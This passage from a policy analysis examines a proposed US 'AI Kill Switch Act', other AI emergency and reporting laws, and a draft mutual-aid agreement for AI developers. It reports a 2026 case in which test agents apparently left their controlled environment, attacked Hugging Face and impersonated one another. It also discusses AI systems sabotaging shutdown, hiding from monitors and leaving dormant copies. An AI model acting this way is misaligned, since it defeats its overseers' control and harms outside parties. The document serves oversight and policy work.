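- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
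- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last event has no minimum level of harm. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill requires only an unintended goal. An airline's AI booking agent that started refunding valid tickets might qualify immediately. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that attacks a hospital on a criminal's instructions, because the model would be pursuing its user's goal.

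Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The department could give an order only after determining that an incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Under the bill, a credible risk of catastrophic harm could influence which milder measures companies have to keep ready, but it would not be enough for an order. Some supporters describe a broader power. In the statement from Lieu's office, Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

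After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (presumably the system's operating records). Investigators could then find out why the model had misbehaved, though somebody would have to keep the dangerous weights secure in the meantime. The company would also have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would check this by audit or inspection. The department would report to Congress.

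The bill requires the company to notify the system's operators and users, but not the victims. It also exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit. A company in Hugging Face's position might therefore hear nothing from either the developer or the department, even after both knew whose model had attacked it.

### Appeals and fines

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

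Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would take in about $1.4 million a day, so it would have a strong reason to obey a shutdown order. Above $7.3 billion a year, a day's revenue would exceed the maximum fine. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, and shutting down would save the company some running costs. But the fine would be least effective against the developers with the most customers, whose models could probably do the most damage.

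### Would it have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face attack and by Anthropic's models, but the bill's text may cover neither. The sponsors complained that Anthropic's models were very good at hacking, which is not an incident under the bill.

The bill's exclusion of structured testing may apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which began during what OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes as internal cybersecurity evaluations. The government could answer that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", which the agents had left by 8 July. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

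OpenAI had also not released the research model responsible for most of the activity. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as limited to systems that companies offer to others. The text could also mean that once a company qualifies through one product, the bill covers its other expensive models, and a court might have to decide between the two readings.

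The sponsor's copy of the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Lieu apparently drafted the exclusion without knowing about the case that he and Moran later used to promote the bill. They kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill ten days later.

There is good reason to exclude some tests. Developers deliberately provoke models to resist shutdown or hide their actions, and they might test less if they had to report every success as an incident. Congress could protect this testing with an exemption that applies only while a test's effects stay inside the test environment. Under that rule, the Hugging Face attack would have counted as a reportable incident.

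Even so, an order would have come too late, because the attack had ended before OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. A report due within 15 days of that discovery could have arrived as late as 4 August. The department could not have acted sooner, because nobody knew whose model was responsible. A power to stop models is useful when an owner disagrees or refuses, but an owner that is unaware of the problem needs better monitoring or a faster warning from outside.

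### Where the bill stands

At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. On 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House, so he will have more influence when his party takes control in January.

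Other members of Congress have their own proposals. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that Kennedy, a Republican senator, planned a bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Senators from both parties told the Associated Press they did not expect any AI legislation to advance, so passage in the last weeks of the year looks unlikely.

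### Other emergency powers and reporting laws

Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. The act focuses on oversight before an emergency. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes what is evidently the same proposal, from six lawmakers, for independent audits under a new Commerce Department official. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) adds that the revised version would let the government block dangerous models.

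Transformer also describes two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a problem the company had missed or played down. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the earlier example, this liability could move much of the $200 million daily loss to A and give it a reason to stop.

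California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on developers to report incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares them with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which could encourage a developer to come forward before its lawyers have determined who was at fault. These deadlines don't help while the developer is unaware of the incident.

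The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cybersecurity rules. It would let a minister direct regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangered national security. This could reach a model whose developer was abroad or refused to cooperate, as long as the servers were in Britain. But the bill concerns the security of computer systems, so it might not apply to a model that caused harm without compromising any system. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, so it does not intend to fill that gap with its own rules.

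China treats AI emergencies as part of its general disaster system. According to Zhang and colleagues, its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September divide AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They call for companies that provide AI services to prepare, monitor, respond and recover, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Such monitoring could help an owner who has not noticed a problem more than a stop order would. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped.

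| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The owner, and a host that sells access and earns enough from it | Allows orders to restrict or stop a model after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The owner, with third parties as auditors | Requires audits and lets the government block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The owner | Requires approval before release |
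| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The owner | Places evaluators inside companies and gives third parties a claim for damage |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The owner | Requires reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The owner | Requires reports within 72 hours |
| Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (as introduced) | The host | Allows directions to data centres on national security grounds |
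| China's emergency guidelines (issued) | The company providing the service, which may not be the model's developer | Recommend monitoring and a planned response |

Most of these measures apply to the owner, and few involve a third party except as an auditor or claimant. OpenAI has asked governments to impose security duties on companies that host models, businesses that deploy them, and users. This would benefit OpenAI by spreading the blame, but it also has a practical basis, because a developer can't stop an agent's program on a customer's machine.

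Federal law could also weaken the state rules. As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

### Objections to stop orders

A government could use a stop order against a company it disliked. The AI Kill Switch Act makes this easier than it needs to be, because any unintended goal can count as a loss of control and the first appeal goes to the official who gave the order. Its supporters can point to its requirements for proportionate orders, a report to Congress and court review. They can also argue that the government already stopped two of Anthropic's models under an export law without publishing clear criteria, so a specific law would at least give companies standards to hold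 the government to. But the bill doesn't repeal the export law, so a government could still choose whichever power had fewer limits.

Faster court review would help, because if review took two months, a company could win its case after most of its customers had left. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes an emergency power "subject to prompt judicial review", but the group supports Lieu's bill, which sets no deadline for the court.

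Another objection concerns those customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent test results could lose it mid-shift because an unrelated customer's agent had misbehaved. The bill directs the department to consider the danger to critical infrastructure, and suspending one account would often be enough. Moving the hospital to an earlier version would also work if the fault was new and the developer had kept that version ready. The hospital would still need a backup, since an ordinary outage could also cut off the model.

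An order to stop a model may also be hard to carry out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The bill treats sabotage of a shutdown as an incident, which helps the investigation but doesn't ensure that the shutdown works.

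A reliable stop mechanism would be a new target for attackers. They might break into it, or forge an order to shut down the model that a company's defenders were using against them. The bill limits this risk by leaving the controls with the company, so no government office would hold a switch for every model. Before obeying an order, a company could call the department back on a known number and, for a large shutdown, require more than one signature, as under shared authorisation. The rules requiring the mechanism would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and the government's voluntary standards for shutting down a model would be due after 180 days, so companies might have to start building the mechanism before the standards existed.

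## What could a workable agreement contain?

Most of the laws and bills apply once a government knows that something has gone wrong. Developers could agree among themselves on a narrower, faster procedure that covers whom to call, what to ask for, and what the other company will do in the first few hours. Nobody appears to have published a proposal adapting the space procedure for this purpose, although several proposals cover parts of it.

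### Existing proposals

The closest proposal is in *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026). Tomer Simon, who works in security at Microsoft and used to study how people communicate in disasters, helped Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders write a joint procedure for using social media. He wants AI developers, cloud providers and regulators to write a joint procedure by consensus too. It would define a reportable incident, preserve the evidence and set the terms on which independent investigators could see it. This would improve disclosure, but it would not commit a developer to search its logs or lend a model when a competitor asked.

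In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, much as pilots report to NASA's aviation safety system, and would promptly notify affected organisations. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that members would have to keep detailed records of what went wrong. Prompt notice would help in an emergency, but most of the plan is about learning from incidents afterwards.

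The leading developers have promised each other less. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the industry had no formal process for reporting incidents, and that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The developers signed a White House accord later that month. Deutscher's article on it, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), mentions regular meetings to set standards, where they could draft a common procedure, but no promise of mutual help. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has cited airlines as a precedent for competitors cooperating on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Seventeen Chinese companies made safety commitments in December 2024, but the commitments that Zhang and colleagues describe concern each company's own models.

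Researchers have also planned for losing control of AI. Gruetzemacher (2026) surveys these plans in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. They include a playbook by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) and a framework by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Gruetzemacher's own plan includes shutting down networks and power supplies, which only governments could order. Chatham House similarly wants states and international organisations to have crisis tools ready before they need them. Felstead suggests that developers share computing power for safety work, which is closer to mutual aid, but leaves the terms of a formal agreement to others.

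The draft below is therefore a construction, and no company has proposed it. It adapts the space procedure clause by clause.

| Clause | Draft for AI developers | Compared with the space procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an emergency | An AI agent is entering, damaging or disrupting systems without permission, or a developer cannot stop its own model, and the harm is likely to grow | Changes, because harm to outsiders counts |
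| Exclusions | Ordinary outages, lost revenue, disputes about distillation | Carries over |
| Who may declare | A named manager at the owner or at the affected organisation | The owner-only rule fails |
| Authentication | A call back to a number on file, a signed message and some evidence | Carries over, with evidence added |
| Contacts | A duty officer at any hour, then a manager if customers or secrets are at stake | Carries over in reverse order |
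| Services | Warnings, attribution enquiries, use of a model, suspension of accounts | Changes, and direct control fails |
| Preparation | Tested, agreed but untested, or none | Carries over |
| Priority | Deadlines for enquiries, discretion over everything else | Changes |
| Cost | Warnings and enquiries free, computing and staff at a listed price | Carries over, with prices settled in advance |
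| Liability | A mutual waiver for honest mistakes | Carries over but protects less |
| Drills | Regular tests, including false requests | Carries over, with false requests added |
| End and report | Borrowed access expires, and both sides confirm that the harm has stopped | Changes |

### Declaring an emergency

The definition has to include unreleased models, and tests whose effects have reached the outside world, or it would leave out most of what happened at Hugging Face. Excluding distillation prevents a developer from using the emergency line for commercial disputes.

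A very high threshold would make the agreement useless in the cases most likely to arise. Gruetzemacher plans for incidents in which nobody controls the system and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that threshold, since OpenAI recovered its servers within about a day. The threshold is reasonable for cutting off a power supply but far too high for phoning a competitor. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding when to involve other countries, but a duty officer who only wants a competitor to search its logs should need just a reasonable suspicion and something the competitor can check.

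Under this draft, duty officers could therefore send warnings and enquiries without declaring an emergency. A manager would have to declare an emergency before the company asked for anything more, as a mission operations manager does for a spacecraft. The affected organisation's manager could also declare one, because in July the owner did not know it had an emergency.

Affected organisations will often be outside the agreement. Simon describes an earlier incident, beginning in May 2026, in which OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only about twenty edits in the previous decade. The people who run such a site are unlikely to have an agreement with OpenAI, so they would need a public address to write to and a coordinator who could check who they were and forward their enquiry. The Frontier Model Forum has the legal and technical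 arrangements for confidential exchange, but only among its members. SAFE might suit outsiders better, since Hugging Face helped to draft it and the draft calls for neutral governance.

### Checking who is calling

A spacecraft's owner calls the helper's manager first and then the operational contact. AI developers should call the operational contact first, because a log search commits the helping company to very little and the night shift can start one. That contact would bring in a manager if the request affected customers or trade secrets. Covering the line at all times would take at least five people working 40 hours a week, but developers' security teams presumably have people on call already.

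Calling back on a known number to verify a request works as well for AI developers as for space agencies. The request should also carry a digital signature, because a runaway agent might send a request. According to Simon, agents impersonated each other in their messages in July, until some began signing theirs.

A valid signature does not make a request correct. The same agents signed their messages and still convinced each other, wrongly, that an automated scorer would check whether their transcripts looked legitimate. A duty officer can also be sincerely mistaken about whose model is attacking, so each request should include evidence that the recipient can check against its own records.

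### Services that need little trust

The easiest service is a staffed line for passing on warnings, which gives the caller no power over the other company's systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that organisations respond better to incidents when they have already built relationships with the outsiders they will need.

An attribution enquiry is a little more demanding. The affected organisation sends the time of the attack, some distinctive text that the agent read or wrote, and any server names or storage accounts it has found. Each developer searches its own records, including internal test records, and answers "match", "no match" or "unable to search". The draft might allow one hour to acknowledge an enquiry and twelve to answer it. A developer that finds a match names the person who will deal with it, but need not reveal the customer or describe the model. The DseWiki edits would have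 been ideal for an enquiry, because a developer could have searched for the exact words its model had written.

A reply of "no match" would not clear a developer, because the logs may have expired, the agent may run on open weights, or the developer may have searched carelessly or lied. Each developer should keep a record of its search for a later investigator. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the businesses deploying agents retain information that investigators can request, and identifies activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools as useful. Sending an enquiry to six developers also discloses the breach to all six, so the coordinator should remove the affected organisation's name where it can.

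Vetted responders could also use a competitor's released models with some safeguards relaxed. The lender would approve named engineers beforehand, limit their requests, ban training on the answers and delete the submitted evidence afterwards. The responder should test its access on old attack logs, since the model may still refuse requests from an approved account. It should also have access to models from at least two developers, in case one is offline or is the source of the attack, and should keep an open-weight model in reserve. Apart from the relaxed safeguards, the lender would take on little risk beyond what it already accepts with paying customers. Lending an unreleased model would remain a separate decision.

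Developers could add clean servers and engineers as a paid option. This would require more trust, because the engineers would see inside a competitor's systems.

### Suspending an account

Suspending an account on request needs more trust than any of these measures, because a false report would cut off a customer. The company that sold the account should make the decision itself, which is also safer under competition law. It should suspend the smallest unit it can, such as one key or session, and restore it after a few hours unless the evidence has become stronger.

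How strong the evidence must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *q* be the chance that the report is true, *D* the damage per hour that a suspension would prevent, and *L* the hourly loss if the customer turned out to be innocent. Suspension is worthwhile when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or

*q* > *L*/(*D* + *L*).

Suppose the damage is $1 million an hour. If an innocent customer would lose $50,000 an hour, the company should suspend the account even if it thinks the report has only a 5% chance of being true. If the account belongs to a reseller whose customers would lose $5 million an hour, the chance has to exceed 83% to justify suspension. In that case, the company should ask the reseller to find the harmful user, unless the harm is too urgent to wait. The formula treats the two kinds of loss as equal, which would be hard to defend if the agent were endangering lives.

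### Why direct control stays out

Direct control of a competitor's model requires the most trust and has the weakest case. In July, giving Hugging Face or Anthropic the power to stop OpenAI's models would not have helped anyone discover that they needed stopping, and it would have created a new route for attackers. Two developers with unusually high trust in each other could still add shared authorisation for a stop, but the common agreement should not require it. The agreement should exclude the transfer of weights altogether.

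For AI developers, searching for a system that has gone astray is the service worth standardising. This differs from practice in space, where forwarding the owner's commands is a standard service and finding a stray craft is a special one.

### Preparation, price and liability

The three levels of preparation would suit AI developers well because companies can choose a level for each service. Two developers might make committed arrangements for enquiries, testing the contacts and message formats every few months, but only acknowledged arrangements for help from engineers. Companies outside the agreement would get non-registered support through the coordinator, on a best-efforts basis and after a longer wait.

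Searching logs disrupts a helper's other work much less than lending an antenna does, so a fixed deadline is reasonable. Lending servers or engineers is more like lending an antenna. A helper should be free to refuse such requests, particularly if it has an emergency of its own, but it should give its reason in writing so that an auditor can check it later.

Warnings and enquiries should be free, because negotiating a fee could take longer than the search. They also require so few resources that a competitor has little reason to break its promise to help. Developers could charge for computing and staff time using a price list agreed beforehand, and send the bill after the emergency.

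The companies could waive claims against each other for honest mistakes, such as a false match or an account suspended in good faith, but the waiver would not cover claims by customers. A developer that finds a match may also be legally required to report the incident to a state. No contract can cancel that duty, so a developer that wants to avoid reporting might not search very hard. The agreement could treat a refusal to search as a breach. It could also state that a match is not an admission of fault, as the European code of practice does for incident reports, though this clause would bind only the companies that signed.

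### Ending the emergency

The AI developer and the affected organisation should both confirm that the harm has stopped before an emergency ends. A spacecraft's owner can end an emergency alone because it can see that the craft has recovered, but an AI developer may stop its model and miss a program that an agent left on somebody else's server. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original problem, and warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices.

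Borrowed access should expire on a fixed date anyway, so that a slow investigation does not become a permanent account with a competitor.

Each side would then write a report, as space agencies do, and outsiders need a way to check the reports. Simon points out that the fullest account of the July attack came from investigators who worked on OpenAI's premises, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from it. The agreement should settle beforehand who may see the original logs and what their owner may withhold.

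### July 2026 under this agreement

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI told it on 20 July whose agents were responsible. An attribution enquiry could have shortened that gap on these assumptions:

- OpenAI has joined the agreement, and Hugging Face has registered as an outside responder.
- Hugging Face sends its enquiry on 16 July.
- Its investigators already have the OpenAI server's name or the agents' storage account, or they send a suitable line of text with the time.
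- OpenAI searches the records of its internal tests and finds the match the same day.

In this best case, the enquiry saves four days. It could not have prevented the compromise of Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July. OpenAI could have used the time to warn the other services its agents had entered and to help find stolen passwords that still worked. It could also have stopped the test before its agents took over a cluster of its own research servers on 19 July, even if the answer had come as late as 18 July. But if Hugging Face found no useful evidence until 20 July, the agreement would have saved no time.

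An enquiry during the attack might have limited the damage to Hugging Face, but someone there would first have had to connect the alerts on Saturday 11 July, which the agreement could not have ensured.

Approved access would have helped with the forensic work, because Hugging Face's engineers could have begun with Anthropic's models. After those models refused, GLM 5.2 did the work in hours, so approved access might have saved only a little time. A hospital that could not run a large open-weight model on its own machines would gain more.

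The agreement would probably not have helped with the Medicare breach, because Services Australia had apparently not noticed the agent and so had no reason to send an enquiry.

### Drills

Developers may already be rehearsing some of this on their own. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are running scenarios of a runaway AI. A joint drill would also test the contacts between companies, and it could be modeled on the space agencies' trials.

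| Drill | Space trial it follows | What happens | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Solar Orbiter's rehearsal | Two developers go through every step, from the first call to suspending a test account | Time until the right account stops |
| Acknowledged | The French and Japanese search | B runs a harmless agent on A's model and reports it with the wrong time | Time to attribute the agent |
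| Non-registered | Cebreros and Hayabusa2 | An outsider with no arrangement calls on a Saturday night | Time to reach a person who can act |
| False request | None | A tester impersonates a member and asks A to suspend an account | Share of false requests refused |

The second drill includes a deliberate error because a victim's clock may be wrong or its logs incomplete. In every drill, timing should start with the first attempt to make contact. Starting only when the helper accepts the request, as the space agencies do, would leave out the delay that mattered most in July.

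The drills should also count the genuine requests a company refuses, because it could refuse every false request simply by refusing everything. They should include enough false requests to give a useful estimate of how often the company accepts them. If a company refuses all of 20 false requests, its true rate of accepting them could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to refuse about 60 in a row to lower that limit to 5%.

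Small exercises can mislead. In a search-and-rescue exercise run by Simon, the team using social media found 95.45% of the simulated casualties, while the team using only conventional methods found 86.36%. Those percentages correspond to 21 and 19 out of 22, so the difference may have been only two casualties. Developers should therefore repeat their drills with different staff and at different hours before relying on the results, and share failures as well as successes.
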